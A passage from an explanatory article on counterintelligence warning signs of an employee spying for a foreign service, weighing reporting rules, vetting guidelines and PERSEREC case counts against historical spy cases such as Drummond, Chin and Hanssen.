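# Counterintelligence warning signs of a recruited employee and their reliability

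## What counts as a warning sign

Counterintelligence is the work of detecting and stopping spying by foreign intelligence services. It partly concerns an organisation's own staff, because employees can hand over information that an outsider would have to break in to get. Governments therefore teach employees to watch for warning signs, which official texts call "indicators". These are observable behaviours or circumstances that security officials believe make it more likely that a colleague is spying. The familiar ones are hidden foreign contacts, more money than their salary explains, unusual interest in data and changes in attitude.

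Most of the public evidence about these signs is American. *Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002) recounts how the US government had often dealt with spies quietly before it began to prosecute them in open court in the late 1970s. The trials left a public record. Since 1986 the Defense Department has also run a personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, which collects and counts the cases.

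### How an employee comes to spy

A foreign intelligence service can recruit someone who already has access to classified information. Nelson Drummond, a US Navy clerk in London, spied for the Soviet Union for five years. In 1958, a man working for Soviet intelligence started a conversation with him as he walked home from work. The man already knew a good deal about Drummond, above all that he was always in debt, and offered him £250. When the Navy moved Drummond back to the United States, his handler (the intelligence officer who directs and pays a spy) kept in touch and gave him a small camera to photograph classified documents at work.

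Other employees volunteer. Robert Lee Johnson, an Army sergeant who had been passed over for promotion, crossed into East Berlin in 1953 and offered to defect. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, persuaded him to return to his job and steal documents instead. Johnson then recruited a friend, another sergeant, and both ended up with Soviet handlers.

An intelligence service can also plant someone by having its own agent apply for the job, as Czechoslovakia did with Karl Koecher at the CIA. Such cases are uncommon in the public record. In *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019) studied 83 people convicted over the removal of Defense Department material and found nine who had sought a particular job in order to steal. That count may overstate planting, because the category also includes people who turned down a promotion to keep their access.

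Volunteers outnumber recruits. Among the same 83 people, Jaros and colleagues counted 47 volunteers, 24 recruits, and 28 people who at some point dealt with an undercover agent in a sting. These categories overlap, and seven people fitted none of them because nothing showed that they had tried to pass the material on. Herbig (2017) reports in *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* that 60% of the 67 Americans who began spying in 1990 or later volunteered and 40% (27 people) were recruited. A foreign intelligence service directly approached only 16 of the 27 recruits, and friends or relatives drew in the other 11.

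The typical spy in the American data volunteered, whereas most awareness training describes an employee whom a foreign officer has cultivated. This matters for reading the figures on warning signs, because foreign services coach their recruits. Of the 32 people in Herbig and Wiskoff's study whom a foreign service had recruited, 31 passed information, compared with 62% of the 94 volunteers. Many of the other volunteers were caught in an FBI sting or drew attention with a clumsy first approach to an embassy. A coached spy probably gives colleagues less to notice than an amateur does, though nobody has measured this directly.

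### Signs, risk factors, violations and proof

Debt like Drummond's is a risk factor. It may make a person easier to recruit or more willing to volunteer, but it can exist without any spying. If Drummond had suddenly paid off all his debts on a clerk's wages, the repayment would have been a warning sign because it would have suggested that he had an unknown source of money.

Taking a classified file home is a rule violation, and the employer can deal with it without knowing why it happened. People break such rules out of haste or laziness as well as treachery. The violation becomes a warning sign when its pattern looks like intelligence gathering, for instance when the files have nothing to do with the person's work.

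Warning signs are not proof, which is evidence that a person took protected information and passed it, or tried to pass it, to someone with no right to it. The case of Michael Allen, a civilian clerk for the US Navy in the Philippines in 1986, shows the difference. His colleagues noticed warning signs like heavy photocopying, free spending and boasts about dealings with foreign agents, and they reported him. Navy investigators then filmed him copying classified documents and stuffing them into his clothes, and a court sentenced him to eight years in prison.

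Researchers do not always distinguish risk factors for spying from signs that it is under way. Herbig's coding separates personal troubles that might trigger spying, general security concerns, and indications that spying has already begun, such as unexplained wealth. Jaros and colleagues count all "pre-arrest" behaviour together, so all 83 of their subjects are recorded as having mishandled protected information. Such mishandling is close to being the crime itself, and Jaros and colleagues concede that by the time it appears, it is probably too late to intervene.

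### Four questions to ask of any sign

After an arrest, newspapers and official reviews often report that the signs "were there". That can mean several things, and it helps to ask four questions in order:

- Was the sign present?
- Could anyone see it?
- Did anyone notice it?
- Did anyone act?

Jeffrey Carney, an Air Force sergeant in Berlin who gave documents to East Germany, said from prison that people twice walked in on him while he was photographing classified papers in an unsecured room. They apologised for interrupting and left. The warning sign was in plain view, but by his account they did nothing, and it is unclear whether they noticed anything odd. A secret foreign bank account, by contrast, may exist for years without colleagues having any way to see it. Better training might have helped with Carney's visitors, but only a check of financial records could reveal the account.

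The value of a warning sign depends on its hit rate, the share of spies who show it, and its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent employees who show it too. If nearly all spies work late but so do nearly all of their honest colleagues, working late is almost useless for identifying spies, even if it appears often in the histories of famous ones. The base rate, the share of all employees who are spies, also matters. When it is very low, most employees who show even a fairly good sign will be innocent.

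### The reporting list: Directive 5240.06

The main American list of warning signs for colleagues is in the Department of Defense's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* (2011), usually cited as Directive 5240.06. It binds the armed forces, the reserves, the department's civilian employees and, through their contracts, its contractors. Staff must take training within 90 days of starting and every 12 months after that. They report what they see to a counterintelligence office or, if none is available, to a security officer, supervisor or commander, who then has 72 hours to pass it on. The Navy's criminal investigators, NCIS, put the same list on a handout with a telephone number, a text line and an offer of rewards up to $5,000.

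The list has three tables. The one on foreign intelligence has 24 items, among them:

- contact with anyone known or suspected to be associated with a foreign intelligence service
- unexplained visits to foreign diplomatic premises
- attempts to widen one's access by volunteering for duties beyond the normal job
- unwarranted work outside normal hours
- keeping classified material at home
- asking a colleague to sign as witness to the destruction of documents that the colleague did not see destroyed

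A table on terrorism adds ten items, and one on computers adds 19, including unauthorised downloads, unauthorised USB devices and excessive browsing of internal file servers.

Military personnel who fail to report can be punished under the Uniform Code of Military Justice, and civilians under their disciplinary rules. In the foreign-intelligence table, this applies to items 1 to 22. Failure to report the last two items, odd foreign trips and unexplained affluence, cannot by itself justify punishment. The same is true of the last terrorism item, repeated visits to terrorist websites, and the last nine computer items, which include excessive browsing.

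The directive does not explain the split. One reason may be that some signs take more judgement to recognise. A clerk can tell whether a colleague used a forbidden USB stick but can hardly be blamed for misjudging whether the colleague could afford a car. This is not a full explanation, because hacking and malicious code are also exempt.

The affluence item shows how hard some of these signs are to use. It covers expensive purchases that a person's income does not support, sudden repayment of large debts, and attempts to explain wealth by an inheritance, luck in gambling or a successful business. A spy might well offer such an explanation, but so would an honest employee who had inherited a house.

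The foreign-intelligence table includes nothing about attitude. It omits grievance, divorce, drinking and disillusion, which are prominent in popular accounts of why people spy.

The directive's amended text of May 2013, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 5240.06* (2011), was set to expire on 17 May 2021 unless the department renewed it. The department issued a further version, *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting (CIAR)* (2020), on 31 August 2020. The directive was still in use in mid-2025, when the Department of the Army's *Counterintelligence Awareness and Reporting* (2025) took effect to implement it. The Army updated the tables for its own people, added one on technical signs, and gave soldiers and civilian employees 24 hours to report an incident. None of these texts shows whether the department, now called the Department of War on its official list of directives, *DoW Directives*,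 changed the directive again in 2026.

### The vetting list: the Adjudicative Guidelines

A security clearance is a government's formal decision that a person may see classified information. US officials make that decision using the Adjudicative Guidelines, which have 13 headings. In the 2005 version, which Jaros and colleagues used, the headings are allegiance to the United States, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, financial considerations, alcohol consumption, drug involvement, psychological conditions, criminal conduct, handling protected information, outside activities and use of information technology. Security Executive Agent Directive 4 replaced that version in June 2017 and kept the 13 headings.

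Each heading covers conditions that count against a person, which Jaros and colleagues broke down into 75 "disqualifying factors". Despite the name, a factor such as a relative abroad or a period of debt does not end a career by itself, because officials also weigh how serious the problem is and whether something mitigates it.

Officials use the guidelines, unlike the directive, to judge whether a person is reliable enough to hold secrets, and most of the headings would matter even if there were no foreign spies. Herbig and Wiskoff say that vetting is not designed to identify spies and has not done so. At least six people in their data received or kept a clearance while already spying. One was Clyde Conrad, an Army sergeant who began spying in 1975 and whose Top Secret clearance the Army reaffirmed in 1978.

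The two systems overlap in the duty to report. Under Executive Order 12968, issued in 1995, employees are "encouraged and expected" to report information that raises doubts about a colleague's fitness for a clearance. That includes a colleague's drinking or debts, which the directive's foreign-intelligence table leaves out.

### What the lists rest on

Judging by the public record, the warning signs are based more on experience than on research. The directive's 23 references are all laws, policies, instructions or memoranda, and none is a study of spies. Two of the memoranda are about detecting espionage early through "anomalies", so the idea has existed inside government since at least 1996. But the directive cites no data on how often any sign occurs.

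Better evidence may exist in secret. The Army's regulation provides for releasing information from closed counterintelligence investigations for training, which suggests that real cases shape what staff learn, though outsiders cannot check how well they do so.

Public research on espionage began late. In 1985, after the arrest of John Walker, who had sold Navy codes to the Soviet Union for some 17 years, an official commission complained that there was little research on espionage and personnel security. PERSEREC grew out of its recommendations. Herbig and Wiskoff reviewed others' work up to 2002 and found five attempts to compare cases. The Air Force studied 23 spies from its own ranks and concluded that they had no fixed characteristics that could be used to build a profile. Project Slammer, in which the government interviewed convicted spies from 1983 to 1998, looked more promising because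 interviewers also spoke to friends, relatives and co-workers and gave many of the spies psychological tests. But the interviewers asked different people different questions under different conditions, without rigorous definitions, and the project was suspended.

### The three PERSEREC studies

That leaves PERSEREC's own counts as the main public source for how often each sign appeared in known spies.

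| Study | People | Who is included | Points to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herbig and Wiskoff | 150 | US citizens who spied or tried to, 1947–2001 | Authorities never prosecuted 14 of them; for many personal problems "unknown" counts as "no" |
| Herbig | 209 | The same database, extended to 2015 | Adds more leak, export-control and economic cases; some people never convicted |
| Jaros and colleagues | 83 | People arrested after 19 November 1985 and convicted by the end of 2017 for removing Defense Department material | Includes leakers and people with no known recipient; leaves out other agencies' secrets |

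All three draw on open sources such as press reports, books and court papers. In the 2019 study, two researchers separately coded each case on 392 variables, and a third settled any remaining disagreements. Careful coding could not fill gaps in the published record, and even a basic fact such as marital status at the start of the offence was unknown for 42 of the 83.

The hit rates from these studies can therefore be too low or too high. Reporters investigate the lives of famous spies and barely mention obscure ones, so drinking, debts or foreign relatives will often have gone unrecorded, which makes the counts too low. The rates can also be too high because the studies contain only people whom the authorities identified and whose cases became public, and an employee who behaved oddly was presumably more likely to end up among them than one who gave nothing away.

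The three studies are also not independent. The 2017 count adds people to the 2002 database, and the 2019 study covers many of the same cases under a different definition. When all three agree, it is partly because they describe the same people.

The most serious gap in these studies is that none includes a comparison group of innocent employees, so they provide hit rates but no false-alarm rates. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 80% of their spies had shown at least one behaviour or condition of concern under the Adjudicative Guidelines, but said they could not tell how much this differed from the rate among other people with a clearance.

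## Unreported foreign contacts and travel

Concealing a foreign contact or trip is a warning sign of spying when an employee knows they must report it and either keeps quiet or gives a false account. Having a foreign friend or spouse, or taking a holiday in Prague, is not a sign in itself. The sign can exist only where a rule requires reporting, so an engineer who never mentions dinner with a foreign diplomat does not show it if the firm has no such rule.

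Security officers usually have only a missing report from which to infer concealment, but people also fail to file reports because they forget, misread the rule or think a contact too trivial to mention.

Benjamin Bishop's case is one of the clearest examples of this sign. Bishop, a retired Army lieutenant colonel, worked as a contractor at the US Pacific Command in Hawaii and held a Top Secret clearance. In 2011, aged 59, he met a 27-year-old Chinese graduate student at a defence conference and began an affair with her. He had to disclose his contacts with foreign nationals, but Herbig recounts that he listed her under a masculine version of her name. He also gave her classified information, some of it on nuclear war plans. A court sentenced him to seven years and three months in prison, and prosecutors never charged the woman. Even in this case, the false name is ambiguous evidence of espionage,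 because Bishop was married and may have used it to hide the affair.

### What clearance holders must report

For Americans with clearances, the duty comes from Security Executive Agent Directive 3, which took effect in June 2017. The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence, who sets clearance policy for the whole government. The directive applies to nearly everyone with access to classified information or in a "sensitive position", including contractors and consultants, though not to the President or members of Congress. They must report three kinds of unofficial contact:

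- any contact with a known or suspected foreign intelligence service
- a continuing association with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy
- any contact with a foreign national that involves an exchange of personal information

A foreign national is anyone who is not a US citizen or national, including people who live in the United States. Employees must report even online friendships with foreign nationals, but not casual public contact. After the first report, they need to update it only if the relationship changes significantly. Each agency makes its own rules for contacts at work. These contacts can give a spy cover, as when the CIA approved Aldrich Ames's early meetings with Soviet officials.

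Before a private trip abroad, employees must submit an itinerary and get approval. They must report any changes to it within five business days of returning. In an emergency, they must at least tell a supervisor before leaving and file the full report within five business days of returning. Holders of Top Secret clearances must also report foreign bank accounts, property and business interests, voting in foreign elections, and any foreign roommate who stays longer than 30 days. Employees who break these rules can lose their clearance.

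Most reports of foreign contacts and travel are routine. *Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3*, a staff briefing from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, explains that when an agency knows an employee's plans, it can warn of threats beforehand and help if something goes wrong.

The rules on contacts are vaguer than the rules on travel. Jones points out in *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3* that contacts need only be reported "as soon as possible", though many websites wrongly apply the five-day limit to them. The directive also doesn't define "personal information". ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with clearances, questions whether anyone could report every exchange of such information, especially diplomats, who meet foreigners constantly.

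Directive 3 also requires employees to report one another, but the warning signs it lists are matters such as drinking, debt, crime and unexplained affluence. It covers foreign contacts and travel only through a catch-all for anything that raises doubts about a colleague. Apart from the foreign-contact items on the Defense Department's own list, the system depends on people reporting their own contacts and travel, which a spy has good reason not to do.

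### How often spies had foreign ties, and how often they hid them

Jaros and colleagues coded foreign influence in some detail for their 83 offenders.

| Behaviour before arrest | People (of 83) | Are handlers counted? |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with a foreign relative, friend or associate that could have raised the risk of exploitation | 44 | No |
| Foreign connection that could have created a conflict of interest | 40 | No |
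| Failure to report a foreign association when required | 42 | Yes |
| Unauthorised association with a foreign intelligence service | 38 | Yes |
| Conduct, especially on foreign travel, that may have left the person open to pressure | 11 | Not specified |

The figures of 44 and 40 count ties, many of which may have been fully declared. Only the 42 measures concealment, and it does so poorly because it includes unreported contact with handlers. A spy who reported his handler would have turned himself in, so for anyone with both a handler and a duty to report, failing to report is part of the crime. A count of those who hid some other foreign contact would be more useful, because an investigator might have found that contact before finding the handler, but the study does not give one.

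The figure is only 42, probably in part because some of the 83 had no duty to report. Seventeen held no clearance when they began, and the status of another 13 is unknown. Gaps in the public record will account for other cases. Most of these people were also active before 2017, and the rules varied more between agencies then. The study gives no hit rate for unreported travel because none of its 75 factors covers it.

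Herbig and Wiskoff counted how many of their 150 spies had "foreign attachments", meaning relatives abroad or non-citizen relatives in the United States, emotional ties to such people, or foreign business or professional ties. They found that 66 (44%) had at least one. The share was 84% among the 32 people recruited by a foreign intelligence service, but 33% among volunteers and 32% among those recruited by family or friends.

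That gap is large, but the true gap may be smaller because the press is less likely to have mentioned the foreign relatives of obscure volunteers. Herbig and Wiskoff write that the pattern "does not cast doubt on the future reliability of citizens with foreign connections", but suggests that foreign services are more likely to target them.

### Larry Wu-tai Chin

Chin spied for China inside the CIA for decades, and his foreign ties were no secret, since they made him useful as a translator. Born in Beijing, he went to work for the US Army's liaison office in China in 1943. Investigators believed the Chinese Communists had already trained him and planted him there, according to Marcus and Pichirallo in *Chin Believed Planted in U.S. as Spy*. During the Korean War he was an Army interpreter and deliberately mistranslated what Chinese prisoners told their interrogators, according to Asia Times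 (2021). He joined the CIA in 1952 and became a US citizen only in 1965. Wines (1985), in *Bigger Role Laid to Suspected Spy*, reported that he had very wide access to secrets and was much more than a low-level translator. The usual figure of 33 years of spying presumably runs from 1952 to his arrest in 1985.

He was recruited as a student, before any American agency employed him, so he had no duty at the time to report his most important contact. Only an unusually good background check in wartime China could have found it.

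His later journeys were easier to notice. Herbig and Wiskoff describe him flying to cities around the world to hand documents to Chinese couriers. His family, the airlines, border officials and perhaps colleagues could have known he was away. He would have looked to them like a man on holiday, and only surveillance at his destination could have revealed the courier.

These accounts do not make clear whether Chin told the CIA about the trips. If he hid them, comparing his leave with airline or passport records might have exposed him. If he declared them and lied only about their purpose, no single trip would have looked suspicious, and someone would have had to study years of itineraries to see a pattern. He retired in 1981, and even under today's rules his duty to report would normally have ended once he lost his access to classified information.

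A defector exposed Chin. Wines (1986), in *Spy Reportedly Unmasked by China Defector*, identified the defector as a senior Chinese intelligence officer. A jury convicted Chin in February 1986, and he killed himself in his cell a few weeks later.

Other spies met their handlers in third countries. Herbig reports that Kendall Myers, a State Department analyst, and his wife Gwendolyn met Cuban officers in Mexico, Jamaica, Argentina and elsewhere. In 1985 Marta Velazquez and Ana Montes, who both spied for Cuba, flew to Madrid, where Cuban agents gave them false passports for a flight to Prague. There they received another set for the flight to Cuba. Travel records in their real names would have shown a trip to Spain.

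A rule limited to hostile countries would have missed all these journeys. That is a good reason for Directive 3 to cover nearly all foreign travel, but security staff must then look for a few false itineraries among a great many honest ones. *SEAD 3 Unofficial Foreign Travel Reporting*, from DCSA, the Defense Department agency that oversees security at contractors, reports more than a million cleared employees in industry alone, at 12,000 sites.

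### An honest employee who forgets

Suppose an engineer with a Secret clearance has parents in Seoul. She declared them when she applied, and she files an itinerary each time she visits. Then her father has a stroke. She flies out the same night without telling her supervisor and spends two weeks at the hospital. While she is there, a cousin's friend who works for a government ministry helps her find a specialist, and they exchange phone numbers and family news. She comes back to a pile of work and never reports the trip.

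She has broken the travel rule and probably the contact rule. Her file now looks much as a spy's might, with an undeclared trip, an undeclared contact with a foreign official, and close relatives a foreign service could use to pressure her.

A security officer would want to know whether she had reported earlier trips, spoke openly about this one at work, and answered honestly when asked about it. It would also matter whether she had tried to mislead anyone, as Bishop did, because giving a false name is much harder to explain as forgetfulness than leaving a form blank. These questions are sensible, but no published study shows how well the answers separate spies from careless employees.

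People with family abroad also have more chances to miss a report. If every employee, however loyal, forgets to report one foreign trip in 20, someone who visits her parents twice a year for a decade has a 64% chance of missing at least one report. A colleague who goes abroad only twice in that time has a chance of about 10%. She is more than six times as likely to have a violation on file, although both are equally careful. A disciplined spy may report every trip on time and lie only about whom he met.

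### Do foreign ties predict spying?

Some people would go further and treat the ties themselves as a warning sign, whether or not the employee has hidden anything. Their argument has three steps:

1. Foreign ties are more common among spies than among other employees.
2. The ties help to cause the spying.
3. An employee with foreign ties is therefore likely enough to be a spy to deserve suspicion.

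Birthplace figures give some support to the claim that foreign ties are more common among spies. Herbig and Wiskoff found that 17% of the spies they studied were naturalised citizens, compared with the 3.8% they give for the US population in 2000. But the right comparison is with people who have similar jobs and access, because intelligence agencies need staff who speak foreign languages and know other countries. Soldiers and officials posted abroad also marry and make friends there. More than half of those recruited by a foreign service began spying outside the United States, so a foreign posting may explain both the tie and the recruitment. The difference could well remain in a fair comparison, but nobody has published one.

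Herbig's later count shows the share of naturalised citizens rising.

| Began spying | Native-born | Naturalised | Native-born with foreign business or professional connections | Naturalised with such connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 53 | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| 1980–1989 | 62 | 12 | 6 | 8 |
| 1990–2015 | 44 | 23 | 19 | 20 |

Even in the latest period, two-thirds of the offenders were native-born. Foreign connections had also become much more common among offenders, but a check based on birthplace would have missed most of the spies, including many with foreign ties. Jaros and colleagues found 17 naturalised citizens among the 57 people whose origins they could establish, but still concluded that there was no demographic profile apart from being male.

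Foreign ties clearly led to spying in some cases. The KGB forced Svetlana Tumanova to spy by threatening her family in the Soviet Union, and Ronald Humphrey passed State Department papers to North Vietnam while trying to get his common-law wife out of the country. Herbig and Wiskoff judged that foreign ties influenced the spying in at least a quarter of the 32 cases of recruitment by a foreign service. Divided loyalty was a motive for 17 of the 23 naturalised offenders in Herbig's latest group, compared with 13 of the 44 native-born. She cautions against attributing the rise in this motive to naturalised citizens alone.

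Recruiters' choices about whom to approach could explain much of the link between family abroad and spying, even if employees with and without family abroad are equally loyal. For example, a foreign service might approach 100 of 1,000 employees with family abroad and 100 of 10,000 without, and recruit one from each group. The rate of spying would then be ten times higher among those with family abroad, although the people approached in both groups were equally likely to refuse. Real refusal rates are unknown because the public studies include only people who spied or tried to.

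A higher risk matters to an employer whatever its cause, but the cause affects what the employer should do about it. If the risk is higher because recruiters seek these employees out, it makes sense to warn the employees how an approach usually begins and to make it easy and safe to report one. Treating them as suspects would give them a reason to keep quiet.

Higher risk does not justify suspicion, because very few people with foreign ties offend. If naturalised citizens make up 3.8% of the million cleared employees in industry, there are about 38,000 of them, not counting government employees or native-born employees with relatives overseas. Herbig's 23 naturalised offenders come from the whole country over about 25 years, and some never held a clearance. Even if the true risk is several times the average, almost everyone flagged for foreign ties would be innocent, like the scientists whom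 US authorities wrongly accused over their links with China.

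## Unexplained wealth and debt

The Adjudicative Guidelines list both debt and unexplained wealth under financial considerations, but the two signs usually appear at different times. Debt may come before the spying, while unexplained wealth may result from it, but only if the foreign service pays. A sudden repayment of large debts can combine both signs.

Nelson Drummond, the Navy clerk in London, showed nearly all of this. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that upheld his conviction in *United States of America, Appellee, v. Nelson Cornelious Drummond, Appellant* (1965), put his total pay at $24,000, usually about $500 for each delivery of documents, and wrote that he used it to repay debts. In November 1961 he demanded and got $6,000, which he used to buy a bar and grill in Newport, Rhode Island. Ruder (2025), in *Treasonous Tides*, a history of spying on the US Navy, puts that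 sum at about $50,000 in today's money.

Drummond's colleagues knew about his debts. According to a Navy publication that Ruder quotes, he had "expensive vices" and borrowed constantly. The Soviet money evidently never cleared his debts for good, so a credit check at almost any point would probably have shown that he was short of money, as many honest sailors were. Buying a bar was much more unusual, but Ruder mentions nobody who asked how a clerk in debt had paid for it. A Soviet military intelligence officer who was secretly informing for the FBI led investigators to Drummond.

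Drummond, too, may have tried to volunteer before he was recruited. Ruder cites a Navy file in which he allegedly telephoned the Soviet embassy to offer his services and was turned down, before any agent stopped him in the street. Debt would have been his motive whether he volunteered or was recruited.

### What each kind of check can find

A credit record lists loans, late payments and defaults, so it is good for finding debt and can show that a large loan has suddenly been paid off. Bruce Ott, an airman who tried to sell documents to the Soviet Union in 1986, would have been easy to spot. A friend quoted by Herbig and Wiskoff said that Ott bounced cheques, overused his credit cards and lost his car to repossession. But credit records do not show cash, savings or private loans. Richard Miller, the first FBI agent indicted for espionage, was struggling with a mortgage and eight children when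 he passed documents to the KGB for $50,000 in gold and more in cash. His credit record might have shown the mortgage trouble, but it would not have shown the KGB's payments.

A financial disclosure form asks employees what they own, owe and earn. A spy can leave things out, so the form is mainly useful for giving investigators something to compare with bank and property records. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who kept some of the money the Soviets paid him in a bank account in his own name, later said that a full investigation of his finances might have exposed him.

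Colleagues mostly see an employee's spending. Herbert Boeckenhaupt, an Air Force sergeant who gave code material to the KGB from 1963, bought a series of vehicles with the proceeds and was fond of Avanti sports cars. In *Boeckenhaupt v. United States* (1968), the Fourth Circuit upheld his 30-year sentence and noted that he was under suspicion before he met a Soviet embassy employee in April 1966. Herbig and Wiskoff use the cars to show how noticeably some spies spend, but they do not say that the cars led to his detection.

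### How often known spies showed the signs

The public counts vary a good deal.

| What the researchers counted | Study | People | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debts that made the person willing to sell information | Herbig and Wiskoff | 58 of 150 | 39% |
| Increased spending that did not fit known income | Herbig and Wiskoff | 27 of 150 | 18% |
| Any financial problem under the guidelines | Jaros and colleagues | 21 of 83 | 25% |
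| Inability or unwillingness to pay debts | Jaros and colleagues | 9 of 83 | 11% |
| Unexplained affluence | Jaros and colleagues | 8 of 83 | 10% |

Money was the sole or main motive for 84 of the 150 spies Herbig and Wiskoff studied. They had some detail on the finances of 64 of the 84. Half of those 64 cases involved debt, and a fifth involved greed. About half of the 84 bought things that seemed beyond their means: six bought homes, 14 bought vehicles, and 20 spent so freely on other things that people around them noticed.

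Those 40 buyers outnumber the 27 people in the table whose spending did not fit their income. Credit may explain part of the gap. An employee who takes out a mortgage he can't afford is living beyond his means, but the money came from a lender. His colleagues may mistake his debt for unexplained wealth.

Jaros and colleagues found that money was the most common motive in their study too, for 40 people, but only 21 of the 83 showed any financial problem. They concluded that the motive came from greed rather than debt. That goes further than their data allow, because greedy spies who got paid should have shown unexplained affluence, which was just as rare. Both low figures may reflect gaps in the public record.

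The studies also divide by different totals. Herbig and Wiskoff's "half" refers to the 64 cases with known details, so it means 32 people, or 21% of all 150, which is much nearer to the 2019 figures. But 32 is well below their count of 58 people with debts, and they do not reconcile the two. These numbers support only a rough hit rate for debt, between about 10% and 40%.

### Wanting money and getting it

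Unexplained wealth can be a warning sign only if a spy is paid enough for others to notice, and most spies never are. Herbig gives the payments by period but leaves out people whose payment is unknown.

| Began spying | Money the sole or main motive | Received nothing | Received $10,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947–1979 | 30 of 68 (44%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 25 of 54 (46%) |
| 1980–1989 | 47 of 74 (64%) | 41 of 68 (60%) | 13 of 68 (19%) |
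| 1990–2015 | 25 of 67 (37%) | 34 of 50 (68%) | 12 of 50 (24%) |

The clearest case is the 1980s, when money was the main motive more often than in any other period but most of the spies earned nothing from spying. Many were young servicemen whom the FBI intercepted at the first attempt. In the 2002 study, 34 of the 39 people caught before they could pass anything had money as a motive. They had no proceeds to spend, though they may well have had debts.

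Since 1990, money has become less common as the main motive, mostly because more people have spied out of divided loyalties, and people who spy for a cause often do not ask for payment. Money was still a motive for 37 of the 67 people in the latest group in Herbig's study, or 55%. The study's summary gives 28%, but that is money's share of all 134 motives she recorded for the group, and many people had several.

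The shift from military to civilian spies probably matters as well. In the 2002 study, money was a motive for 59 of 73 military spies but only 45 of 77 civilians, and about three-quarters of the people who began spying after 1990 were civilians.

These figures give a rough upper limit for the hit rate of unexplained wealth today. If everyone in the latest group who received $10,000 or more had spent it visibly, and nobody else had, the sign would have appeared in 24% of the cases with known payments. If all 17 people whose payments are unknown had also received that much and spent it visibly, the share would be 43%. The true rate is probably well below either figure, since some spies save their money or spend it quietly. The 10% and 18% in the earlier table are more realistic, though gaps in the record may make them too low. A programme that relied on this sign would therefore miss most spies.

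Small payments can also pass as ordinary income. James Fondren, a retired Air Force lieutenant colonel, set up a consulting business whose only client was a friend working for Chinese intelligence. The friend paid him $800 to $1,500 for each of the 30 "opinion papers" he wrote between 1997 and 2008, some of which contained classified information. That comes to at most $45,000, or about $4,000 a year. From 2001 Fondren also had a senior job in a military liaison office in Washington, and the extra money would hardly have changed how he lived.

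### Innocent explanations

Colleagues may notice that an employee has surprising wealth, but it is unexplained only if someone has looked for an explanation and failed to find one. Many explanations are ordinary. An employee may have inherited a house from an aunt, or a clerk may be married to a surgeon. An engineer may have bought shares 15 years ago that rose in value, or may work for an AI lab and have just sold some of her stock in it.

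Honest wealth of this kind usually leaves records, such as a will, a payslip or a brokerage statement. An investigator with the employee's consent can check them in an afternoon, but a colleague can't. The check is easier if the employee has a Top Secret clearance, because Directive 3 requires people with that clearance to report any unusual gain of $10,000 or more, including inheritances. An employee who reported the aunt's house at the time has little to explain later.

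Spies also have ordinary explanations for their wealth, and some are partly true. Larry Wu-tai Chin made a fortune by investing his Chinese payments in property, so investment profit presumably accounted for much of his wealth. Michael Allen's free spending helped make his colleagues in the Philippines suspicious, but he owned a used-car business, a bar and a cockfighting ring. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who paid cash for a house and drove a Jaguar, said his money came from his wife's family.

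A plausible source of income is not enough to clear someone. The investigator has to check whether it could have produced that much money at that time. A changing explanation can also be a warning sign. James Hall, an Army warrant officer who sold documents to the Soviet and East German services, lived lavishly and gave conflicting accounts of how he could afford it. People with a real inheritance have less reason to change their story, although some will lie to keep a family matter private.

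Debt poses a different problem because it nearly always has an innocent cause, such as divorce, illness, a bad loan or careless spending. Herbig and Wiskoff cite research from the late 1990s that found money trouble to be a constant problem among junior military personnel, the group that produced many of the failed spies of the 1980s. They give no rate for cleared employees as a whole. If, hypothetically, 39% of spies and 25% of honest colleagues of the same age and rank had serious debts, debt would be only about one and a half times as common among the spies.

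### What financial checks have achieved

The old periodic reinvestigations have a poor record. Hall passed two while he was spying. Army sergeant Clyde Conrad, whose clearance was reaffirmed in 1978, passed one in which investigators did not question his apparent wealth.

They did better with debt. David Boone, an Army codebreaker, volunteered to the Soviet Union in 1988. Two years later, the Army revoked his access after a reinvestigation found his debts. He resigned in 1991, but nobody suspected him of espionage until 1998. The check worked as vetting because it ended an unreliable man's access to secrets, but it didn't reveal that he was a spy. Like Drummond, Boone was still in debt well after he had begun to spy.

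Long gaps between reviews were part of the trouble. When Herbig and Wiskoff wrote in 2002, people with Top Secret clearances went five years between reviews, and those with lower clearances went 10 or 15. PERSEREC was then developing an automated system to check credit, criminal and travel records continuously. Herbig and Wiskoff expected it to find more serious problems, sooner and at lower cost, partly because some employees left before their next review. They also suggested continuing the financial checks for a while after people left sensitive jobs, in case they suddenly came into money or fell into debt.

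The Defense Department has since adopted continuous vetting, which includes automated credit checks. Finding more debtors earlier helps vetting, but it doesn't show that the checks find spies. Herbig's review of how spies were detected, which runs to 2015, lists financial analysis only among the miscellaneous methods, and only for a person already under suspicion. This evidence is weak because agencies often conceal how they caught someone, but it is consistent with the limits of credit data, which show debt much better than hidden income.

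Financial checks can also do harm. Thomas Cavanagh, an engineer working on stealth aircraft at the defence contractor Northrop, ran up debts when his marriage failed in 1984. His five-year review was approaching, and he feared that investigators would find the debts and that he would lose his clearance and his job. He tried to sell classified documents to the Soviets, but the FBI intercepted him. Fear of the review was part of his motive, which is a good reason for employers to offer help with debts before they threaten anyone's clearance.

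## Unusual access to data and breaches of handling rules

An employee shows this warning sign by seeking, copying or removing information beyond what the job needs, or by breaking the rules for handling information. Examples include a payroll clerk who opens files on submarine engines and an analyst who takes a secret folder home for the weekend. Unlike debts and foreign friendships, which belong to an employee's private life, this sign appears at work, where spies usually get their information.

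Unlike debt, unusual access to data is part of the spying itself, because nobody can pass on a document without first obtaining its contents. It also tends to leave records, such as lists of requests or opened files, which an employer can check without looking into anyone's bank account or marriage. Robert Hanssen left such records when he searched the FBI's case files for his own name.

### Rule-breaking among known spies

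Jaros and colleagues studied 83 people convicted of crimes involving the removal of material. As expected, all of them had mishandled protected information, so the more detailed counts are more useful.

| Behaviour before arrest | People (of 83) |
|---|---|
| Failed to follow the rules for protecting information | 81 |
| Disclosed protected information to unauthorised people | 74 |
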